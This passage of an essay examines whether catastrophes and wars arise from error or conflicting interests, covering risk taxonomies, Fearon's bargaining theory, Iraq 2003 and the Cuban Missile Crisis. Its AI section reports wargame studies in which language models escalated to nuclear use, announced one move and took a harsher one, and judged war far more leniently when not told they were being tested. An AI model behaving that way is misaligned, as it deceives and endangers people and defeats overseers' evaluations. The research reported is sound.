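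The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that criminal uses such as scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Nobody can yet calculate what share of the harm from AI is deliberate, even for harms that happen every day.

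### Accident, indifference and malice

Sorting harms into intentional and unintentional leaves out people who don't want to hurt anyone but don't much care if they do. Two classifications of large-scale risks make finer distinctions.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if someone invented a technology that by default destroys civilization. By "by default" he means a world like today's, where states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can reliably settle disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom describes four ways it could happen:

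- In "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), a technology has a hidden danger and people set it off by accident. A real example on a smaller scale is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, which was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted.
- In "easy nukes" (Type-1), mass destruction becomes so cheap that a few people who want it can cause it.
- In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), powerful actors such as states gain by using a devastating weapon first.
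- In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), a great many people each gain from an action that does slight damage, and the total is devastating.

In *TASRA*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classify risks from AI by who is responsible and what they expected or intended. The first type is harm that results from many actors' systems interacting, so that no particular person or group is responsible. The next two are accidents, in which an AI has a bigger effect than its makers expected, or a worse one. The fourth is "willful indifference", where the makers expect serious harm as a side effect and go ahead anyway. The last two are deliberate use of AI as a weapon, by criminals and by states.

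| Main cause | Bostrom | Critch and Russell | Would accurate beliefs prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Type-0 | Bigger or worse than expected | Usually, if evidence of the danger is obtainable |
| Many separate contributions | Type-2b | No one responsible | Not if each contributor still gains |
| Indifference | No separate type | Willful indifference | No, unless the harm also hurts the decision-maker |
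| Malice | Type-1 | Criminal weapons | Rarely |
| Rivalry between states | Type-2a | State weapons | Sometimes, as in a stag hunt |

The rows match only roughly. Bostrom has no separate type for indifference because he asks what a technology lets people do and what they would gain by doing it. A company that knowingly sells a dangerous product could fall under several of his types, depending on the product. Critch and Russell's question suits AI misuse better, although their categories can also hide an error. A system built for war, such as Maven, belongs under state weapons, so Minab would count as a deliberate harm even if nobody meant to hit a school.

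Both classifications describe what *could* happen and neither estimates how often it will. Still, only the accidents are plainly errors.

### Why small harms may be a poor guide

Most of the documented misuse is deliberate, but that may be because stealing pays. A person who takes $1 million in royalties can spend it, whereas someone who starts a pandemic or a nuclear war will probably suffer along with everyone else. As the potential harm grows, fewer people stand to gain from causing it, so a larger share of the danger could come from mistakes. This fits Finnveden's claim that hardly anyone powerful wants human extinction, though a coup or a first strike could still benefit whoever carries it out.

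A very rare motive can matter a great deal if enough people have access to a dangerous tool. If one person in a million wants to kill as many others as possible, a billion users would include a thousand such people. Everyone else is safe from them mostly because they lack the ability. The danger therefore depends on uplift, which is how much AI increases someone's ability, and researchers have begun to measure it for biological weapons. A record of harms from a time when these people lacked the ability would not include the attacks they might carry out later.

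The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that one is unlikely. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about four years ago. If catastrophic misuse happened at random at a constant average rate of three times every four years, there would still be about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of seeing none over that period. The actual rate is surely much lower, but showing that requires other evidence. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant as AI systems become more capable.

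Finally, a count of cases gives every case the same weight. Imagine 1,000 recorded harms, of which 900 are frauds that kill nobody, 99 are accidents that kill one person each, and one is a disaster that kills a million. Malice caused nearly all the deaths if that disaster was an attack, and error did if it was a mistake, but the other 999 records would look the same either way. Wars are the obvious place to look for evidence about harm on that scale, since they have killed millions of people and historians have long argued about what the leaders who started them believed.

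## Do rivals go to war because they misjudge each other?

Two states that fight over a province could in principle have agreed on the final border beforehand and kept their soldiers alive. War is therefore puzzling even when the winner gains a great deal, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational, and that some enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer, and he thinks both things matter. But he asks the harder question of why rational leaders who consider all their state's losses would ever fight.

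### The deals that beat fighting

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. The war does *a* of damage to A and *b* to B, measured in the same units. On average, war is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

Suppose they divide the territory peacefully, with A getting a share *x* and B getting 1 − *x*. A prefers this to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, or equivalently if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. So both sides prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so both sides prefer some deal to war whenever fighting causes losses.

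For example, suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 50% of the territory to A and 30% to B, and the fighting wastes the other 20%. Both sides would do better than war with any border that gives A between 50% and 70% of the territory. If A holds only 30%, it has a reason to threaten war, but B would still do better to give up some land than to fight.

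The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries, and Fearon suggests that Hitler may have been an exception. It also assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over. When they can't, they can usually pay each other or trade concessions on other issues instead. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that rivals for an indivisible prize could draw lots, with the same odds as the war, and avoid the damage of fighting. The loser might refuse to accept the draw, but then the obstacle to peace is a lack of trust rather than the indivisible prize.

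### Secrets and bluffs

A deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war still costs each side 0.1, but A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning while B puts A's chance at 50%. A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will offer no more than 0.6, so no border satisfies both. In general, no deal is acceptable to both sides when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than *a* + *b* (here, 20 percentage points).

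If the two sides shared everything they knew, they could agree on the odds. Fearon argues that they don't because each has private information, which is what it knows about itself and has reason to hide or misstate. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Japan knew more than Russia did about Russia's forces in the region and about the Japanese army. It repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia refused because it didn't believe that Japan would dare to attack. Japan could hardly correct this belief, because Russia had no reason to trust Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

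Private information can also cause war between states that agree on the odds. Suppose A makes one demand, which B must either accept or fight over. A has a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost it 0.1. B knows whether war would cost it 0.1 or 0.3, but A knows only that there is a 75% chance that B's cost is 0.3. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but will accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3. Otherwise B will fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. The bigger demand is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 to A on average, so A does better by making it, despite the 25% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say so even if its cost were high.

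Similarly, in July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely ignored such warnings because they expected Russia to bluster. Meanwhile, the German chancellor was hiding how strongly Germany supported Austria, since admitting it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. A state can make its threats more believable by mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputations on them, but these steps can themselves lead to war.

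In the example with the two demands, A draws the conclusion a careful reasoner would draw from the obtainable evidence, so better reasoning would not change its decision. Better evidence about B's costs would prevent the war, because A would then demand only what B would accept, but B has a strong incentive to conceal that evidence.

In practice, some evidence of a rival's strength is often available. Britain, as Japan's ally, understood the Japanese army better than other European powers did. Fearon also points out that if secrets were the main cause of disagreements about strength, a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders less confident of winning, because it suggests that the rival knows something they don't. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way. He suggests that secrets may matter less than leaders' limited ability to work out how a complicated war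 would go, which good advice could improve.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Wars can also occur when both sides are fully informed. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state that would like to accept. The deal fails because both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

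Suppose two such states are dividing an income of $100 billion a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the remaining $80 billion a year. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect 60% of $80 billion, or $48 billion a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect $64 billion a year from a war and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most $36 billion a year. Even if the rising state hands over the whole $100 billion in the first year as compensation, from the sixth year on the declining state's expected total income is higher if it fought at the start.

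Both states would do better with a permanent split of $55 billion for the declining state and $45 billion for the rising one than with a war this year. But the rising state would have no reason to keep to the split next year. Powell shows that war can follow whenever power shifts far and fast enough compared with the cost of fighting. Accurate forecasts don't prevent such a war, because the declining state attacks only if it sees the shift coming.

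German leaders before 1914 feared Russia's growing power in this way. Russia could have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have made it keep the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

A large advantage from surprise creates a similar problem. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it strikes first and 45% if B does, and each side again loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65 of the territory, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, however well they understand each other. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large, because the powers that fought in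 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He also thinks that two states in a stag hunt should be able to avoid war by talking. A state might likewise attack a rival that is about to build a superintelligent AI, for fear of what the rival could order it to do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this risk is significant.

Learning the truth about a rival can even make war more likely. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, a senior British official thought this might or might not be the first step in a German expansion eastwards. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler. By the last days of August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating him if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell concludes that Britain fought because it had found out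 what Hitler wanted. Germany may still have underestimated British resolve in 1939, but Powell thinks this can hardly explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940.

Long civil wars are also hard to blame on ignorance. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, according to figures from Fearon that Powell cites. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's abilities and determination. They may keep fighting because neither can trust the other to respect a settlement.

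### Evidence that leaders misjudge

Fearon and Powell show how rational rivals could end up fighting, but real leaders may not be rational. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) explains how ordinary errors can turn two states that want peace into enemies. One state buys weapons to defend itself and assumes its neighbour understands this. The neighbour sees a threat and buys weapons too. The first state knows it means no harm, so it can think of no innocent reason for the neighbour's purchases and buys more weapons.

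In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that most of the biases psychologists have found push leaders towards conflict. By hawks they mean advisers who favour coercion, are readier to use force and doubt the value of concessions. The biases make leaders exaggerate their rivals' evil intentions, misjudge how rivals see them, feel too optimistic when fighting starts and concede too little in negotiations.

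One of Kahneman and Renshon's examples is a choice between a certain loss of $890 and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Most people choose the gamble, even though its average loss is $900. A leader who is losing a war may keep fighting for the same reason, to preserve a small chance of avoiding defeat. Their claim is about which way people tend to err, so it doesn't imply that hawks are always wrong, and British hawks were right about Hitler in the 1930s.

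Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues (2006) tested the link between overconfidence and aggression in a wargame. The participants came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and were not all students (Kahneman and Renshon, reprinted in Econlib 2015). Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds, they chose between options such as negotiating, surrendering and fighting. Players were overconfident on average, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. This doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the attacks, since competitive people may be both confident and aggressive. Players in a laboratory also risk much less than a head of government does.

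Better evidence about officials now comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, for which Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were attending military colleges that train people for senior posts. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

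Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the estimate and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The officials did know something, because the statements they rated more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

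Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). This is encouraging for AI meant to improve judgment, since such a small intervention made a measurable difference. But the officials who did the reading still scored worse than someone who always answers 50%, and Friedman did not test whether the improvement lasted.

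It is less clear how far these errors lead to war. Overconfidence here means too much certainty, which can also work against war, since an official who is too certain that an invasion will fail will oppose it. In another, more relevant experiment, Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. People seem to lean towards believing whatever claim they are asked about.

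If the general staffs of two rival states each overestimate their own side's chances of winning by 5 percentage points, their estimates will be 10 points too far apart. With war costs of 0.1 each, that would remove half the range of acceptable deals. So a bias of this size would make war more likely but usually wouldn't be enough to cause it. The errors might be larger in a real crisis, because of loyalty and fear, or smaller, because officials spend longer on real decisions than on surveys. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whose work Friedman cites, found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident.

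Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) raises the broader objection that misperceptions also precede peace. For example, leaders on both sides misjudged each other in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A historian who studies only wars will find misjudgements before nearly all of them, but can't tell whether those misjudgements made any difference.

The bargaining model helps explain why so many misjudgements are harmless. An error smaller than the combined costs of war still leaves some deals that both sides would accept. Errors can also make peace easier, because when two states both underestimate their own chances of winning, they would both accept a wider range of deals than if they had judged correctly. To blame a war on misperception, one therefore has to show that the error was big enough, and in the right direction, to rule out a deal the two sides would otherwise have made.

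### Iraq in 2003

Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Bush administration said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme, so the invasion looks at first like the result of a simple error.

Charles Duelfer, who oversaw that team's final report, later wrote *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011) with Stephen Dyson. They argue that neither side would have chosen the conflict if it had known all the relevant facts about the other, which is close to saying the war fails the full-information test. Saddam did not expect a full invasion. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his obstruction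 of inspectors.

American analysts made avoidable mistakes. In 2002 they concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Friedman notes that there was also evidence that the tubes were for conventional rockets, as they turned out to be. He suggests that analysts would have done better to compare several explanations than to ask how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons.

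In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain the invasion of Iraq without assuming that anyone reasoned badly. If a state's weapons programme is easy to see, its rivals can deter it by threatening to attack. If the programme is easy to hide, the state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret, and its rivals may attack on ambiguous evidence before it can finish. If American leaders thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be ten times as bad for them as a war, invading would be worthwhile when the chance of a hidden programme was above 10%. If they put the chance at 20%, they would invade even though they would probably find nothing.

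But this reasoning depends heavily on the war's expected cost. If the true cost is five times higher than leaders think, the chance of a hidden programme has to exceed 50% before invading makes sense. Senior officials assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after removing Saddam, and Friedman writes that they devoted little systematic effort to assessing the long-term risks. In late 2002 the White House budget director suggested that a war might cost $50–60 billion. By 2014 the Congressional Research Service estimated that operations in Iraq had cost about $815 billion.

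In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), David Lake gives Fearon's approach some credit, since Saddam could not credibly promise never to build such weapons. But Lake thinks biased decision-making on both sides was also an important cause. The clearest example is the cost of the occupation. Saddam had reasons to be vague about his weapons, but he wasn't hiding how hard Iraq would be to govern, and American leaders could have investigated this much more thoroughly than they did.

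So error probably played a large part in this war. The mistake about weapons is partly excusable because Saddam had encouraged it, although UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. The mistake about costs is harder to excuse. A president who knew the truth about both would have had a much weaker case for invading. But removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials might have wanted to do it anyway.

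### Do AI models give more peaceful advice?

If misjudgement contributes to wars, leaders might be safer with AI advisers that judge better than they do. Early experiments were discouraging. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models lead imaginary countries and found that several of them tended to escalate conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced all the models tested in both studies.

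In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

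At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. Of the three all-out nuclear wars, Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two began when a random accident, which Payne had built into the simulation, made an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 even more extreme.

Some of the disasters involved misjudgement. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Its opponents were often unprepared for the change. In one game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

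But accurate judgement did not make the models peaceful. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate in the games without a deadline, missing by 85 points on average on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Claude also won all six of its no-deadline games against other models, partly by keeping its word when little was at stake and then escalating further than it had announced. When it played a copy of itself, the two sides believed each other's threats and used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using any. The models' willingness to escalate seems to have mattered more than how well they understood each other, as the interest explanation would predict.

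Payne's games are a limited guide to how an AI adviser would behave. Payne ran only 21, told the models to act as leaders who were trying to win, and in some games told them that the opportunity might not come again. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English and investigates whether the cultural associations of another language can make models more restrained.

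Models can sound much more cooperative than they act. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of American students in four crisis exercises, including ones about Taiwan and the Arctic. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. But in the second round, all six chose significantly more severe actions than in the first. The students also escalated, but only moderately.

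The best models agreed with the students on about 54% of choices in the first round, but none agreed on more than a third in the second. This fall may be partly because the wildfire exercise, which produced the most agreement, had only one round. Agreement with the students is also a poor measure of judgement, since the students may have been wrong.

Advice can also change when the facts stay the same. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in each of 32 situations. The situations combined high or low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic costs. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values,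 and every model's average went down.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support; they didn't clearly give more weight to civilian deaths in general. A government that tests an adviser openly may therefore see more restraint than it will get in a crisis. However, Chupilkin's situations were very simple, and it's unclear from the answers why the models changed them.

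Good advice helps only if the person receiving it uses it well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Both groups identified military targets in a hypothetical task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The results suggest that the cadets' training makes them more likely to use such help appropriately, but the comparison can't prove this.

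None of this explains why the models in Payne's games used nuclear weapons so readily, when no state has used one in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or people may be less restrained than their record implies. There have been few nuclear crises, and historians can study only those that ended without a nuclear war.

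## What does the Cuban Missile Crisis show?

Cockburn (2021) notes in *Defensive, Not Aggressive* that most historians think the Soviet Union and the United States came to the brink of nuclear war in October 1962. Archives in both countries have since released many secret papers, so historians can compare what the leaders believed with what was true.

### The thirteen days

On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in western Cuba. President John F. Kennedy heard the news on 16 October and assembled a secret group of advisers, known as ExComm, who discussed air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. On 22 October Kennedy went on television to announce a blockade, while American forces prepared to invade in case it failed.

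On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That same day, Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo surfaced among American warships. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, privately offered to remove the Jupiters. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles on 28 October.

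### Interests in conflict

Khrushchev had several motives for putting missiles in Cuba. The two strongest, according to Morgan (2023), *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, were to defend Cuba and to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. He had good reason to fear for Cuba. In 1961 the United States had sent about 1,200 exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, and the CIA was still running a secret programme to topple or kill him. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) gives the nuclear totals as 25,540 American warheads and 3,346 Soviet ones. Only a few dozen missiles on Soviet territory could reach the United States, and the missiles in Cuba would have doubled or tripled the number of warheads that could.

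Kennedy and his advisers at first suspected that Khrushchev wanted to trade the missiles for a Western withdrawal from Berlin. Few historians still believe this, because Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis.

Both leaders also had problems at home. Khrushchev's farm reforms had failed, and he worried that China would use a defeat in Cuba to challenge his leadership of world communism. Kennedy faced congressional elections in November, and Republicans were accusing him of being timid about Cuba. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told ExComm that he saw no military problem in the missiles, only "a domestic political problem". Kennedy told his brother he thought Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing. When a president risks a war to stay in office, most of the possible harm falls on other people, so Kennedy's interests conflicted with the public's as well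 as with Khrushchev's.

Glaeser argues that all these aims were minor compared with what both sides stood to lose. American planners expected a general nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions of people, and neither leader wanted one. But Khrushchev took risks on purpose. He compared his policy to filling a glass until the water bulges above the rim without spilling. Such pressure may be a rational choice for the weaker side, but it leaves very little room for mistakes.

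### Mistakes on both sides

*The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a secret CIA estimate dated 19 September, accepted that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But the analysts judged that sending them would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. They wrote that the Soviets evidently recognised that an offensive base might provoke the American intervention they were trying to prevent. The analysts predicted Kennedy's reaction well but misjudged Khrushchev's reasoning, since the first missiles had reached Cuba ten days before the estimate.

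The analysts could have done better with evidence the CIA already had. In 1959 the Soviet Union secretly stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany for six months. CIA analysts reported this in January 1961, but the people who wrote the September estimate apparently never saw the report, Morgan writes. As with the school in Minab, someone had recorded the crucial fact where the people who needed it didn't look. Officials had also stopped direct U-2 flights over central Cuba for five weeks because they feared losing a plane.

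There were more than 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but the CIA assumed there were no more than a couple of thousand, according to Glaeser, who gives no source for the lower figure. An invasion would therefore have killed far more Soviet soldiers than Kennedy's advisers expected and put Khrushchev under more pressure to respond.

They also didn't know that the Soviets had brought tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on a battlefield. Morgan counts 104 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets, 6 for coastal defence missiles and 6 bombs for aircraft. In November the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, ordered 98 of them home, all but the 6 for coastal defence. American intelligence never detected any nuclear warheads while they were in Cuba, from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*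 (2022). On 26 October the CIA's director, John McCone, showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna launcher and told him it could fire nuclear weapons, but nobody followed this up. McNamara learned that the tactical warheads had been in Cuba at a conference in Havana in 1992.

Historians disagree about who could have ordered their use. Morgan writes that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, at first had authority to use them against a landing. On 8 September the military drafted an order that would have let him do so if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky declined to sign it. On 27 October Malinovsky, code-named TROSTNIK, forbade Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, any nuclear use without orders from Moscow (*Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, 1962). However, the cruise missiles had no locks, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched one. Three of these missiles,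 with warheads about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, were close to the American base at Guantánamo.

Such orders could guarantee little. Soviet troops shot down a U-2 that day, although Khrushchev had forbidden them to fire on these planes. Officers in Cuba expected an invasion, feared that the plane's photographs would help it, and couldn't reach Pliyev, so his deputy gave the order to fire. The next day Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty". ExComm assumed that Moscow was responsible and couldn't understand why Khrushchev would attack while offering a deal. Kennedy had said he would retaliate if a U-2 was lost, but he decided not to.

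Khrushchev could have made the same mistake about the other U-2. It had been collecting air samples near the North Pole to look for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, and strayed over Soviet territory on its way back to Alaska. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles went to escort it home. The flight was routine and nobody had thought to cancel it, but Soviet commanders could have taken it for reconnaissance before a bombing raid.

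### Submarine B-59

B-59 was one of four Soviet submarines near Cuba, each with a single nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal B-59 to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but there is no evidence that it reached the submarines' captains. The temperature inside B-59 had passed 120°F (49°C), men were fainting, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, didn't know whether war had begun.

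The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. He said Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and he credited Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, with helping to stop him. Orlov's story became famous after a 2002 conference in Havana, when the director of the National Security Archive said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World reported.

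Arkhipov's only known public account, a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive published in English in 2022, is much more guarded. He said that the submarine surfaced because its batteries were exhausted. Planes then flew 20–30 metres above it, fired more than 300 shells, and blinded Savitsky with their searchlights. Arkhipov said only that a captain could have dived at that point, believing that he was at war. He did not say that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, or describe anything he himself did to prevent its use.

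Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, later said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo. In his account, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, because a signalling officer was blocking the ladder, which gave Arkhipov time to notice that the Americans were signalling and call Savitsky back. Ketov wasn't on board, and neither Orlov nor the two other B-59 officers who confirmed the order saw what happened on the conning tower.

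The accounts conflict about what Arkhipov did and how far the order got. Many people thought he had also persuaded Savitsky to surface, but the two other officers' recollections support his statement about the batteries. The gunfire is also in doubt. One of the officers remembered tracer bullets, but according to Ross, the historian Serhii Plokhy concluded that the plane was dropping flares to light the scene for photographs. Morgan now thinks B-59 was not quite as close to firing as people used to believe. If the torpedo story is true, Savitsky mistook a warning for an attack, and a calm officer with a better view corrected him.

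### Would better-informed leaders have acted differently?

When Khrushchev decided to send the missiles, he expected to keep them secret until they were ready. He also expected Kennedy to put up with them, as he himself had put up with American missiles in Turkey. He was wrong about both. HistoryNet reports that his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, had warned him that the Americans would find the launchers and bomb them, and that his foreign minister had predicted a political explosion in the United States.

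A Soviet marshal had told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) reports that officers who inspected the sites in July found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. This news apparently never reached Khrushchev. According to a longer text of the article, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, Malinovsky kicked a military adviser under the table at a meeting in June when the adviser began to say that the missiles would be impossible to hide.

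Khrushchev also had an alternative, as several aides and Cuban officials urged him to announce a defence pact and send only conventional forces. Morgan thinks this might have deterred an invasion with much less danger. A Khrushchev with the same goals and accurate beliefs would therefore probably not have sent the missiles secretly, so the decision looks like an error. The conclusion is weaker for his other main goal, since conventional forces would not have narrowed the nuclear gap. Better advice alone probably would not have changed his decision either. An AI adviser has no career to lose and might have told him about the palm trees, but Mikoyan did speak up and Khrushchev ignored him.

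The American debate about an air strike is a less clear case. Kennedy favoured a strike at first. But on 21 October the general who would have led it told him that even a large attack would destroy only 90–95% of the missiles, which means two to four of the 36 medium-range missiles sent to Cuba would have survived. Kennedy's military advisers told him that a single missile could cause 600,000 casualties in a major city, according to Publishers Weekly's review of Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*. If all the remaining missiles had hit major cities, they could have caused 1.2 to 2.4 million casualties. Kennedy chose the blockade partly because it would kill fewer people and give Khrushchev time to think. He could still order a strike later.

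The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to bomb Cuba and then invade it. Their advice did not allow for the tactical nuclear weapons there, which would have made an invasion look far more dangerous. Better information would have weakened the case for invading, but it could have strengthened the case for a surprise strike. If the Americans had known where every missile and warhead was, the general might have promised to destroy them all, and Kennedy would have lost one of his best reasons for waiting.

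Certainty about the nuclear balance could have been dangerous in a similar way. American leaders knew they were far ahead, but they could not be sure of escaping retaliation. Soviet long-range missiles took hours to fuel, and some were not ready to fire. A president who knew exactly which ones could be launched might have been more willing to risk a nuclear war, or even to start one. This is speculation, and according to *Annals of Blinksmanship* in The Wilson Quarterly, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later denied that nuclear superiority had settled the crisis.

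In two real cases, accurate information also seems to have made things worse. In October 1961 a senior American official publicly revealed how far ahead the United States was. This deprived Khrushchev of a bluff he often used and increased the sense of weakness that led him to gamble on Cuba. In September 1962, when Soviet missiles were already on their way to Cuba, Kennedy warned of grave consequences if the Soviets put offensive weapons there. After learning how seriously Kennedy took the matter, Khrushchev sent additional tactical nuclear warheads in case of an invasion.

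By 27 October both leaders were looking for a way out, and much of the remaining danger came from false beliefs about who had ordered what. If each had known that the other side's U-2 incident was unauthorised or accidental, he would have had no reason to escalate over it. Khrushchev learned by telegram that day of a letter in which Castro urged him to launch a full nuclear attack if the Americans invaded, and this made him keener to settle.

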